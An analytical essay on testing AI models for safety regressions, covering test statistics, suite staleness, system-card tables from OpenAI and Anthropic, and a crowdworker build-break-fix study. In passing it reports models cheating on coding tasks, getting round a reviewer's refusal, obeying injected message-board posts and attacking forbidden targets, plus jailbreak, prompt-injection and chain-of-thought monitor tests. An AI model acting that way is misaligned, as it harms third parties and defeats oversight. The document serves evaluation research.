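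The missing skills matter more for a standing suite than for a research benchmark, because a suite made only of the earlier version's failures has few tests on which a later version could regress. SQLite's developers avoid this problem because most of the inputs they keep from fuzzing never triggered a bug. An AI developer could likewise add a random sample of prompts that the old model handled well.

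Drawing cases from the failures of several models makes the comparison fairer. If testers try the 10,000 prompts on both models and pool the failures, each model fails about 24% of the pooled suite, which correctly shows that they are equal. But a third model with different weak spots would fail only 5.9% and look four times safer than either, so testers need to probe every model they want to compare. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining several models, but note that this costs more and still leaves too many disputed questions in the set.

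Alternatively, the developer could build the suite from a random sample of all the prompts, including those that no model had failed. Every model would then get a fair score. But a random sample of 590 prompts would produce only about 35 failures per model, too few to study any one kind of failure closely. Bowman and Dahl still prefer this kind of test, provided researchers make it much larger or much harder.

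### How much a clean sweep proves

If a model fails each prompt independently with probability *p*, it passes all *n* prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with passing every prompt, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this probability 5%. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

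Claude Opus 4.7 got a perfect score on Anthropic's election test, but the test has only 600 prompts, so the model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%. If a million people asked it questions like the ones in the test, up to 5,000 of them could get a bad answer.

The rule assumes that the prompts are independent, but variants of one seed are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured a similar effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. Allowing for this made the margin of error three times as large as the usual formula gives, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

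Suppose a language model wrote the 600 prompts from 40 seeds, 15 for each. If the variants of each seed always passed or failed together, the developer would in effect have 40 observations, and the limit would be about 7.5%. The actual limit is between 0.5% and 7.5%, depending on how alike the variants are. A developer can estimate it by treating each seed's variants as one group, as Kaplan did with the six paraphrases of each of his questions.

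Running the same prompts more often doesn't solve this. If a model answers each of the 600 prompts ten times and never fails, the developer can be confident that the model rarely fails those prompts, but has learned little more about how it will respond to a new one. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question cut the variance by half, and no number of extra answers could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

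Miller's formulas also assume that the questions are a random sample from some larger population, but red-team suites are not random samples. So if a model passes every test, the result bounds its failure rate only on prompts like those in the suite, not on subjects the testers never tried.

High scores also make it hard to detect a decline. A developer would need about 4,700 independent prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%, using the usual 5% significance level and comparing only each model's total failures. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 1,000 questions. According to Bowman and Dahl, detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

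Small suites can miss large changes. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the model. When he found no change, he reported how large a change could have gone undetected. Developers could do the same in their system cards, since "no regression" is much less informative if the test would have missed a ten-point drop.

### Telling a regression from noise

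*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares run-to-run variation in a model's answers to "flaky" tests in ordinary software. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality, which fits Ma and colleagues' argument for judging groups of cases against a threshold.

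The easiest way to make such a test more sensitive is to compare the two models prompt by prompt. Suppose each model answers each of a suite's 600 prompts once, and the old model fails 30 while the new one fails 45. A developer who looks only at these totals might dismiss the increase, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Now suppose the developer compares the results prompt by prompt and finds that 25 went from pass to fail and 10 went from fail to pass. If the model had not really changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Thirty-five tosses give a split at least as lopsided as 25 to 10 only about 1.7% of the time, so the same sweeps now give fairly strong evidence of a regression. The comparison works better because it ignores the prompts on which both models got the same result. Miller recommends paired comparison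 wherever two models have answered the same questions, since it needs no extra testing.

Developers should read the 25 prompts that went from pass to fail, but that number means little without the 10 that went from fail to pass. If a model fails each of 60 prompts half the time and reliably passes the rest, about 15 prompts will go from pass to fail between any two sweeps of that model, and about 15 from fail to pass.

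To find out whether results on a particular prompt have got worse, the developer has to run it many times on both models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running a regression test 20 to 50 times and comparing the whole distribution of results. Even a model that passes all 20 of 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 14%.

The guide also proposes a "flakiness budget", under which a test that passes 85 to 95% of the time is acceptable and one that passes 40 to 60% of the time needs a redesign. This may suit a test of whether an agent can book a meeting, but it would be a mistake in a safety suite. If a prompt gets a dangerous answer half the time, the fault is in the model, and a developer who rewrote the prompt until the results were steady would lose the finding.

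Miller advises against making the results steadier by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. A model that gives a harmful reply 30% of the time at the setting users get might never give it at temperature zero.

Other settings can hide a regression completely. Kaplan trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step, a copy whose training data was three-quarters harmful did about as well on the self-interest questions as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the good answer 30 percentage points less often. A developer that ran its suite only with reasoning on would have reported no regression, even though some customers turn reasoning off to save money. Kaplan tested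 only two small models and caused the damage on purpose, but running a suite both ways takes little extra effort.

A suite's score also depends on the instructions around each test case. Ma and colleagues found that one update to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lowered accuracy by 9.6% when the prompt gave a simple instruction and raised it by 5.1% when the prompt also included two worked examples. Over half of the updates they studied helped some prompts and hurt others. A developer that changes both the model and the system prompt between two sweeps can't tell which one caused a difference in score. It can avoid this by keeping the prompt fixed or by running both models with both prompts.

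### False alarms across many categories

Kaplan checked his method by sampling each of 40 model versions and settings twice, so any difference between the two samples had to be noise. On the self-interest questions, his 95% confidence intervals still indicated a difference in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected from a test that is wrong 5% of the time.

False alarms add up when a suite tests many categories. Suppose a developer tests 50 categories, and each test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If a new checkpoint is no worse than the old one, the developer will still get 2.5 alarms on average, with a 92% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Over 20 such checkpoints, it will get about 50 false alarms. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, or they may retrain the model to fix a problem that doesn't exist and cause a real one elsewhere.

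The developer could use a stricter threshold. If each test raises a false alarm only 0.1% of the time, the chance of any false alarm on a checkpoint falls to about 5%. But the developer can then detect a real drop as reliably as before only if it is about one and a half times as large.

In most cases it is better to keep the loose threshold and rerun any category that triggers an alarm, with fresh answers from both models. A false alarm then has to happen twice, so the average number falls from 2.5 per checkpoint to 0.125, or about one in every eight checkpoints. The old model has to answer again too, because an unusually lucky baseline could otherwise trigger the alarm both times. For categories such as biological weapons, where a miss would be far worse than an unnecessary investigation, the developer may prefer to investigate every initial alarm.

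Merging the categories into one score would avoid the problem of many tests, but it would hide real changes. Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, even though two of them had clearly shifted. In one update that Ma and colleagues studied, average accuracy fell by 16.8% on one dataset and rose by 11.8% on the other.

### Training on the test

If the developer trains the model on the 590 failed prompts and the model then passes all 590, the developer can't tell whether it has learned the right behaviour or only memorised the answers. The company in the voting story avoided this by keeping its 200 test cases out of training, which made them a held-out set.

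How much a held-out set shows depends on how developers split the data. If a language model writes 400 variants of a tester's question and the developer trains on half and tests on the other half, many test cases will be near copies of training cases. It is better to keep all variants of the same original question on one side of the split. A model that passes has then at least learned to handle questions it wasn't trained on, though those questions still concern the same kind of failure.

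Holding out a whole category from training is a harder test. The developer might train the model to avoid election misinformation and needless refusals, then check whether it has also become more honest about its use of tools. If it has, the training probably changed the model's behavior more generally. If the election score improves but the tool-use score doesn't, the developer has fixed one problem and shouldn't expect the fix to help with undiscovered ones.

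Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which this difference was large. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then began to misbehave in other ways. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked well behaved on chat tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. If the researchers had tested it only on held-out chat prompts, they would have concluded that the fix had worked.

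A developer should not release a model with a known failure just to keep a category untrained. It can instead hold out the category when training an experimental copy, test that copy on it, and then train the release model on everything. This takes an extra training run for each category, and someone has to decide what counts as a separate category. Training on election misinformation and testing on health misinformation, for example, is barely a harder test than holding out some of the election cases.

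A held-out set also loses value when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each of which fails any given prompt 5% of the time, and runs the same 600 held-out prompts on all of them. By luck, the best of the 20 will show a failure rate of about 3.3% on average. If the developer picks that checkpoint and publishes its score, it will seem to have removed a third of the failures, without having trained on any test case. Generating and scoring new answers from the chosen checkpoint corrects this. Google DeepMind never lets developers see the prompts in its assurance evaluations. This protects against training on the test, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of selection if the developers could see the scores of many checkpoints.

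### How a suite goes stale

Software tests become less effective at finding bugs over time. Beizer (1990) called this the pesticide paradox in *Software Testing Techniques*, arguing that any method used against bugs leaves behind subtler ones that it can't catch, and so "test suites wear out". Programmers who get feedback on their mistakes stop making them, so better feedback wears the suite out faster. AI developers speed this up by training models directly on red-team findings.

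A stale suite can still catch an old failure that comes back, but it no longer reveals current risks. A suite can go stale in five ways.

A test is saturated when new models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Bowman and Dahl describe how the organisers of SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rejected most of the tasks researchers submitted in 2019 because a leading model already matched people on them. Within about two years, models had effectively saturated all eight tasks on which that model had done poorly. Developers usually respond with harder cases, as OpenAI did with its Production Benchmarks. To check whether a saturated suite still detects regressions, a developer could use Kaplan's method of deliberately damaging a copy of the model, then see whether the score drops.

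A suite built from an old model's failures can be out of date as soon as a new model arrives, even if no one has trained on the suite. The second model in the example failed only 5.9% of the suite because most of its weak spots were ones the suite didn't cover. The developer will notice this only if testers probe the new model and find failures about as easily as before.

Training towards the test raises the score on the suite faster than it improves the model. Developers can do this without training on any test case, for example by writing training examples that closely resemble the test cases or by repeatedly choosing the checkpoint that scores best. A widening gap between the model's score on the suite and its score on a test set the developers have never used is a sign of this.

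Attacks and ordinary use also change after a suite is written. People invent new jailbreaks, and a voter who used to ask a chat assistant for the registration deadline may now tell it to fill in the form on the state's website. The suite's score on the old questions can still be accurate, but those questions resemble fewer of the conversations that matter. Rerunning the suite won't detect this change, so the developer has to look at recent attacks and use.

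The last route is that the developer attends only to what it measures. If managers review 50 category scores before each release, engineers will spend their time on those 50 categories, and a failure that has no category will probably wait. Beizer described companies that tested hard, shipped a release they believed was their best tested ever, and saw it do worse than any before it. Part of his answer was to keep statistics on bugs, sorted by type, since a company without them can't know how much less effective its tests have become. An AI developer could do something similar by recording every new failure that testers or users report and checking whether the existing suite would have caught it.

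## What successive system cards show: suites rerun, saturated and replaced

System cards are the nearest thing to a public record of how developers' suites have changed. OpenAI's are the most useful because it published at least five between March and September 2026 and kept some tests in all of them. They show that OpenAI reruns old tests on new models and replaces tests that have become too easy. But so many details changed that most scores can be compared only with others in the same table, and sometimes not even with those.

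### Two numbers from Meta

Meta reported on both halves of the cycle in 2023, when it released Llama 2, a family of publicly downloadable language models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 350 people red-teamed successive candidate models while Meta trained on what they found.

Meta tracked how many successful attacks the average tester wrote per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the 7-billion-parameter version. It also tracked the share of successful prompts from earlier rounds that failed on a new candidate, which averaged 90%.

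The 90% is the weaker figure because of the selection effect, and Meta published no baseline from rerunning the same prompts on the old candidate.

The hourly rate avoids this problem, since the testers looked for new failures in each candidate. But it depends on the testers, and would fall if they ran out of ideas. The two numbers are more useful together. If a developer saw 90% of old attacks blocked while testers kept finding new ones at the same rate, it would know that its fixes weren't blocking much beyond the old attacks.

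### From the Standard set to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's older cards relied on its Standard evaluation, a set of requests for content that its policies forbid. The score was the share of responses that a grader judged not to be unsafe. The card for o1, a model released in December 2024, also reported four tests of resistance to jailbreaks. One used jailbreaks from human red teaming, so it was a standing suite built from red-team findings.

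By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, its models were doing so well on the Standard set that it called the set relatively saturated. It introduced the Production Benchmarks, based on difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.2 card that December, and in later cards, that it had built these tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally.

OpenAI also warns that error rates on these tests don't represent error rates in ordinary traffic. Its choice of cases affects comparisons between models too, because a suite built from older models' failures makes the next model look better than it should. OpenAI doesn't name the models whose failures it used, so readers can't tell which comparisons are affected.

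Some of the new tests were easy almost from the start. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100% on extremism and at least 99% on requests for help with nonviolent crime.

OpenAI made most of its later changes in five 2026 documents: the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March), the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July), an update called *GPT-5.6* (August), and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September).

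| Card | New | Dropped, merged or renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Production Benchmarks | Standard evaluation, now nearly saturated |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Multi-turn jailbreak test from red teaming; Representative Prompts | Jailbreak test based on StrongReject |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Health scores adjusted for length of answer | Two tests of whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning; two image tests |
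| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Automated prompt-injection tests | Harassment merged into hate; violence renamed gore; Representative Prompts became deployment simulation |
| GPT-5.6 update (August 2026) | Tests for users under 18 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Fixed jailbreak set; tests of whether the model respects restrictions | Two older prompt-injection tests |

### One name, several scores

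All five documents carry a note that the figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch. OpenAI keeps updating models after release, often under the same name. The latest version is the right comparison for a release decision, because the new model will replace it. But this means an older model's column isn't a record of how that model behaved when it came out.

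Versions with the same name can differ a lot. In August, OpenAI reported separate scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, its previous default model in ChatGPT. On sexual content involving minors, the launch version scored 0.829, the May version 0.991 and the June version 0.939. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the replacements, scored 0.922, which is 0.093 higher than the launch version but 0.017 lower than the June version it replaced. A single column for GPT-5.5 Instant would have hidden this. An addendum to the GPT-5 card also separates versions by date, comparing the August and October versions of GPT-5.

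The larger GPT-5.5 model got a single column in each card, and its scores changed between April and July:

| Production Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 (April card) | GPT-5.5 (July card) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
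| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Violence, later gore | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 | merged | merged |

GPT-5.5 looked slightly better than GPT-5.4 on violent illicit behaviour in April, but three points worse in July. On self-harm, it went from trailing GPT-5.4 by about three points to trailing by seven. OpenAI gives only general reasons for such differences: newer versions, run-to-run variation, and changes in policies, graders and data. An outsider can't tell whether GPT-5.5 itself got worse.

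All 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that appear in both cards match to three decimal places. Models answer with some randomness, so a rerun would almost certainly have changed a few of them. OpenAI probably copied these columns from the earlier card. If so, the July table mixes measurements made at different times, and its least trustworthy comparison is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

In April, OpenAI noted that GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.868 on the hate test because the test included requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI found this fault in the test only because somebody looked into the low score. In July it merged the harassment test into the hate test, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000. But the older models kept their old hate scores, even though they had done worse on harassment. GPT-5.1 is still listed at 0.808, its old hate score, when a merged score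 should fall between that and its harassment score of 0.706. So the July table seems to compare older models on the old test with newer models on the merged one, and the rise from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5 is not good evidence that hateful output became rarer.

The same thing happened with HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of medical conversations. In March, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 a score of 62.6%, less than a point behind GPT-5.2. In April it updated its implementation of the test and recomputed the scores. Before any adjustment for length, GPT-5.4 now scored 55.7%, five points behind GPT-5.2. A change of grader can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-5.4's average answer also shrank from 3,311 characters to 2,275. OpenAI must have run a different version of the model or used different settings. In this case it did recompute the older models' scores, so the April comparison is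 better. But anyone who had concluded in March that the two models were about equally good would have had to revise that conclusion in April.

### How small some tests are

OpenAI doesn't print the number of prompts beside these scores, but some of the counts can be inferred. Every extremism score in the April, July and August tables is a whole number divided by 53, rounded to three decimal places (0.925 is 49/53, 0.962 is 51/53 and 0.981 is 52/53). In the April and July cards, the violence scores, including those listed under the category's later name, gore, are all whole numbers out of 65. The simplest explanation is that the extremism test has 53 prompts and the violence test has 65.

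If so, the fall in extremism from 1.000 to 0.925 reflects four failed prompts. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were equally safe, all four failures would fall on the same model about 12% of the time. GPT-5.4's perfect score is also weak evidence of safety, since a model that fails 5.5% of such prompts on average would still pass all 53 about one time in twenty.

In the July table, GPT-5.5 passed 52 of the 65 gore prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46, a difference that could easily be chance. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, passed 39 and 38. Equally safe models would show a gap of 13 prompts only about 2% of the time, so the decline in the smaller models is probably real. However, one such result is less surprising when three new models are tested in eight categories.

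OpenAI said GPT-5.6 performs much like earlier models except on gore, and pointed to extra protections for users under 18. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, isn't troubled by gore as such but treats the score as a warning sign, since a developer that can't control gore may have lost control of something else. This seems a good reason to keep a category whose failures are not very harmful. With 65 prompts, though, the test can reliably detect only a large decline.

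### Jailbreaks: from a fixed list to an attacker that adapts

Before the launch of GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongReject, an academic benchmark, with one derived from its own red-teaming exercises. In the new test, an attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers, so the suite specifies the attack strategies but not the exact wording.

OpenAI gives the attacker a budget of *n* attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. A small failure rate on each attempt therefore adds up, as it does in a sweep of many cases. If the grader wrongly reports a harmful answer, even once in 50 attempts, that lowers the score as much as a real failure. OpenAI acknowledged this in August, when it called the results "directional rather than definitive" and said it expected the comparisons between models to change as it improved the test.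 GPT-5.6 did about as well on the test as its recent predecessors.

In September OpenAI also went back to a fixed set of adversarial prompts. It reported results on the set for GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model, covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Automated attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models wrote the prompts. Of the biology prompts OpenAI labels high risk, it reports that GPT-5.5 refused 11.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% and Astra 97.3%.

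OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected, because the prompts were designed to break earlier models. This selection effect means that the gap between 5.8% and 97.3% overstates the improvement by an unknown amount. The scores also don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less robust than GPT-5.5, since OpenAI doesn't say which of its models the attackers practised on.

OpenAI made a better case that Astra hadn't simply learned the test. It took half the prompts in each category from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. The category scores combine the two halves, but they are high enough to set a useful minimum for the held-out half. Astra failed 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if all those failures were in the held-out half, it would still have refused 94.6% of that half. For cybersecurity, where it refused 91.5% overall, the same calculation gives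 at least 83%. Astra also improved on the adaptive test, where OpenAI describes the attackers as held out and quite different from those used in training. Those attackers respond to whichever model they face, so it is harder to attribute that gain to Astra having learned the test.

OpenAI also ran what it calls regression testing to check that jailbreaks from previous testing periods no longer worked on Astra, then ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers.

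### The life of a prompt-injection test

OpenAI's test of prompt injection through connectors went from hard to nearly saturated within a year. In prompt injection, hidden instructions in an email or web page are meant to take over the model. Connectors link the model to services such as a user's email. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 on the test, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.998.

OpenAI disclosed in the March card that this test and a companion test on function calls were splits of the data it had used for training, so they didn't measure how well a model would handle new attacks.

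The test still detected what was probably a regression, even though it was nearly saturated and its cases were close to the training data. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. In September, OpenAI retired both tests because recent models had saturated them. Outsiders will no longer see if a later model slips on these attacks as GPT-5.5 did. The decision is still understandable, since a test on which every model scores 0.998 takes up space in a card.

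The replacement uses attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent. OpenAI reports that resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. On a related test of whether users can override the developer's instructions, Astra scored 99.99%, and OpenAI describes that test as saturated too. OpenAI introduced both tests in July, so the second became saturated in about two months, partly because OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red.

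Astra appeared less robust in an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks. Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks from its public competitions against a version of Astra with safeguards on. It estimated that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's internal failure rate of 0.21% applied independently to each attempt, the figure would be about 3%. The two tests use different attacks and scenarios, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is what one would expect if the internal test had become too easy for a model trained against a similar attacker. Gray Swan's comparison of Astra and Sol is fairer than most because the attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI released either model.

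### Tests that OpenAI dropped because of their graders

OpenAI has also dropped tests it no longer trusted. It measures whether a monitor model can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought that its reasoning models write before they answer. In the March card, GPT-5.4 did substantially worse than GPT-5 on two of these tests, Anti-scheming and Memory.

Staff read the cases by hand. In Anti-scheming, the monitor often flagged behaviour that was generally suspicious but was not the failure the grader was meant to detect. In Memory, the model was given a hint and plainly referred to it in its chain of thought. The monitor flagged this, but the grader found that the hint had no effect on the final answer, so the flag counted as a false alarm. OpenAI concluded that much of the decline came from faults in the tests, though for Memory it could not fully rule out a real problem. By April,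 OpenAI had stopped using both tests until it could build better versions.

The explanation is detailed and believable, but a faulty grader applied to both models doesn't by itself explain why the newer one did worse. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.4's chains of thought were much shorter on these two tests, and monitors generally do worse when the chain of thought is shorter. OpenAI removed the two tests that had shown the clearest decline, just after they showed it. Outsiders can't check whether it would have looked as hard for faults in a test that had improved. A developer could remove this doubt by reading the same number of cases from a few tests whose scores went up.

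### Representative Prompts

In March, OpenAI began reporting a second kind of test, Representative Prompts, alongside the Production Benchmarks, which it now calls Challenging Prompts. OpenAI takes recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, deletes the last reply and has the new model write another, which a grader then labels. These conversations are a rough sample of ordinary use and weren't selected for having gone wrong, so the selection effect doesn't arise. The set also can't go stale the way a list of old discoveries can, because OpenAI draws new conversations for each release.

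The drawback is that there is no fixed suite. In March, OpenAI estimated that 0.047% of GPT-5.4's replies would break its harassment policy, and in April it estimated 0.056% for GPT-5.5. In July, after it had reworked the method and renamed it deployment simulation, it estimated 0.0086% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the new figures can't be compared with those in the GPT-5.5 card, so the drop to less than a sixth of the April estimate doesn't show that harassment fell. It also says it couldn't fairly check whether the earlier estimates had come true. The commentator thezvi welcomed the shift towards ordinary traffic but complained that many of the new card's measurements were incompatible with past cards.

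Comparing models within a single card is sound. OpenAI ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the July simulation and found two changes that were unlikely to be noise. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a loose threshold of 10% and didn't correct for the number of categories, so one or both changes could still be false alarms. On the Challenging Prompts for sexual content, Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 (0.948 against 0.944), so the two kinds of test can disagree about the direction of a change.

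The August update happens to include a small test of the selection effect. OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts. One was selected for failure, since it came from conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. Another was representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. If selection were producing much of the apparent progress, the gain should be larger on the flagged set. But compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on both sets, and GPT-5.6 Luna roughly 30% fewer. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the flagged mistakes came mostly from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant, selection would have made the models on both sides of the comparison look better. OpenAI could easily report its safety categories in the same paired way.

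### Rerunning old models on new tests

When a developer changes a suite, it can compare new models with old ones only by rerunning the old ones on the new version. The Astra card, for example, introduced tests of whether a model respects restrictions. In one of them, a second model, called Auto-review, has just refused to let the tested model run a command, and the tested model should either stop or look for a safer way. In the original card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

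OpenAI had slightly updated these tests by 22 September, when it added two smaller GPT-6 models to the card. It ran the new version on those models and again on Sol and Astra. Sol's failure rate rose by nearly half, to 7.3%, although the model itself had supposedly not changed. Part of the rise may be due to chance. Astra's rate stayed at zero. A comparison of GPT-6 Sol on the new version with GPT-5.6 Sol on the old one would therefore have included an error of this size. Because OpenAI published both versions, readers can see how much the results shifted when the tests changed.

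Even when two models take the same test, the way the developer chose it can bias the comparison. Another part of the same suite shows a model a simulated message board whose posts urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI states that it designed and repeatedly revised this test to elicit such behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the message board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%, compared with 27% and 0% for Astra. OpenAI doesn't say which model it used while revising the test. If it was GPT-5.6 Sol, the revisions will have kept whatever worked on Sol, and some of Astra's lead comes from that.

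A third test in the suite grew out of a specific incident. In July, OpenAI's agents were working on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest of those problems by planting a second target in the surrounding infrastructure, which a well-behaved model should leave alone however often it fails at its real task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

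OpenAI picked these problems for their difficulty, not because Sol had cheated on each one, so the set is less skewed toward Sol's failures than a list of failed prompts would be. OpenAI also says it did not build training environments to target this test, although it does penalise cheating in training generally. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that what Sol learned in training carried over to a new situation. OpenAI notes that the test covers only two planted services. In an addition made after the card was published, it cautions that finding no failures in tests like these doesn't establish that the model would respect every restriction elsewhere.

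### Anthropic's automated audits

Anthropic's election tests also changed between 2024 and 2026. Since 2025, its Claude system cards have reported automated behavioural audits, which are less like a list of prompts. In these audits, a language model called the auditor receives a short written instruction to set up a situation. It then plays the user, and simulates any tools the situation needs, in a long conversation with the model under test. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or willingness to help with misuse.

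In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that works the same way, and linked the tool to its audits of the Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models from several developers, using 111 starting instructions. Adding a finding to such a suite takes little work, because a researcher only has to describe the situation in a few sentences.

In each rerun the instruction stays the same, but the auditor writes a new conversation and adapts it to the model's replies. So a developer can't train a model on the exact test, and the suite should take longer to saturate. But the score now depends on the auditor and the judge as well as the model being tested. If Anthropic replaces the auditor with a more inventive one, an unchanged Claude will probably look worse, and if it replaces the judge, the scores could move either way. Comparisons between scores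 from different cards therefore mean little, even if all the instructions are the same. The useful comparisons are within a card, between a new model and earlier Claude models that Anthropic has audited in the same way.

### What outsiders can check

Almost everything in OpenAI's safety tables comes from private material. The Production Benchmarks and Representative Prompts draw on users' conversations, which OpenAI could hardly publish, and publishing the jailbreak prompts might help attackers. Outsiders can run StrongReject, HealthBench and Petri, and can hire independent testers such as Gray Swan or read their reports. For the rest, they can check only whether the published numbers agree with one another, which reveals the copied columns and the mismatched hate scores.

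Some of the missing information would be harmless to publish. The number of prompts in each category would let readers work out the uncertainty, and a date on each column would show whether OpenAI had rerun the older model or copied its score. OpenAI already prints 95% confidence intervals beside the static jailbreak scores in the Astra card and dated versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in the August update, so it evidently doesn't object in principle to publishing this kind of information.

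Outsiders who wanted to continue one of these series independently would also lose access to older models. OpenAI's August models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Once a developer withdraws a model altogether, outsiders can't run new tests on it and have only the scores the developer chose to publish.

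## Experiments on repeated rounds of finding and fixing failures

Readers can't tell from system cards how much a developer's red teaming achieved, because developers change many things between releases and don't publish results for a copy of the model without the fixes. In an experiment, researchers can find a model's failures, retrain the model on them, and compare it with one they trained differently or left alone. The comparison matters most on failures unlike the ones they found.

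### Attackers who return after each fix

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran the cycle at Facebook on a classifier that labels messages as offensive or safe. They first trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labelled safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and asked workers to fool the new version. They did this three times. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on offensive messages that workers had written without trying to fool a classifier.

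Workers found it harder each round to get offensive messages past the classifier. Each worker had five chances, with two tries at each, and on average succeeded 4.56 times in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers then asked workers to continue a conversation with an offensive reply. The average rose to 2.89, because a reply can be cruel even if its words are harmless on their own. After three rounds of fixes, the classifier was much better at judging single messages but still easy to fool in a conversation.

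Dinan and colleagues also computed F1 scores for the classifiers on messages they had kept out of training. F1 combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. On the third round's messages, the classifier trained on all three rounds of attacks scored 59.9, and one trained on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages scored 13.7. The first classifier had an advantage because it had trained on other messages from the same round.

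A better test of transfer is how well the first-round classifier detected attacks that workers wrote two rounds later. It scored 32.1, well above 13.7, despite training on only a third as many offensive messages from crowdworkers. The second-round classifier necessarily scored 0 on the same messages, because a message counted only if it fooled that classifier. The test included only about 100 offensive messages per round, so these scores are rough.

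Three rounds of attacks and fixes lowered the classifier's score on the original Wikipedia test from 83.3 to 78.0, while training on ordinary offensive messages lowered it only to 82.1. The final classifier caught slightly more of the offensive comments (86%, up from 82%), but it raised about two and a half times as many false alarms. Chat models that refuse harmless requests after safety training have much the same problem.

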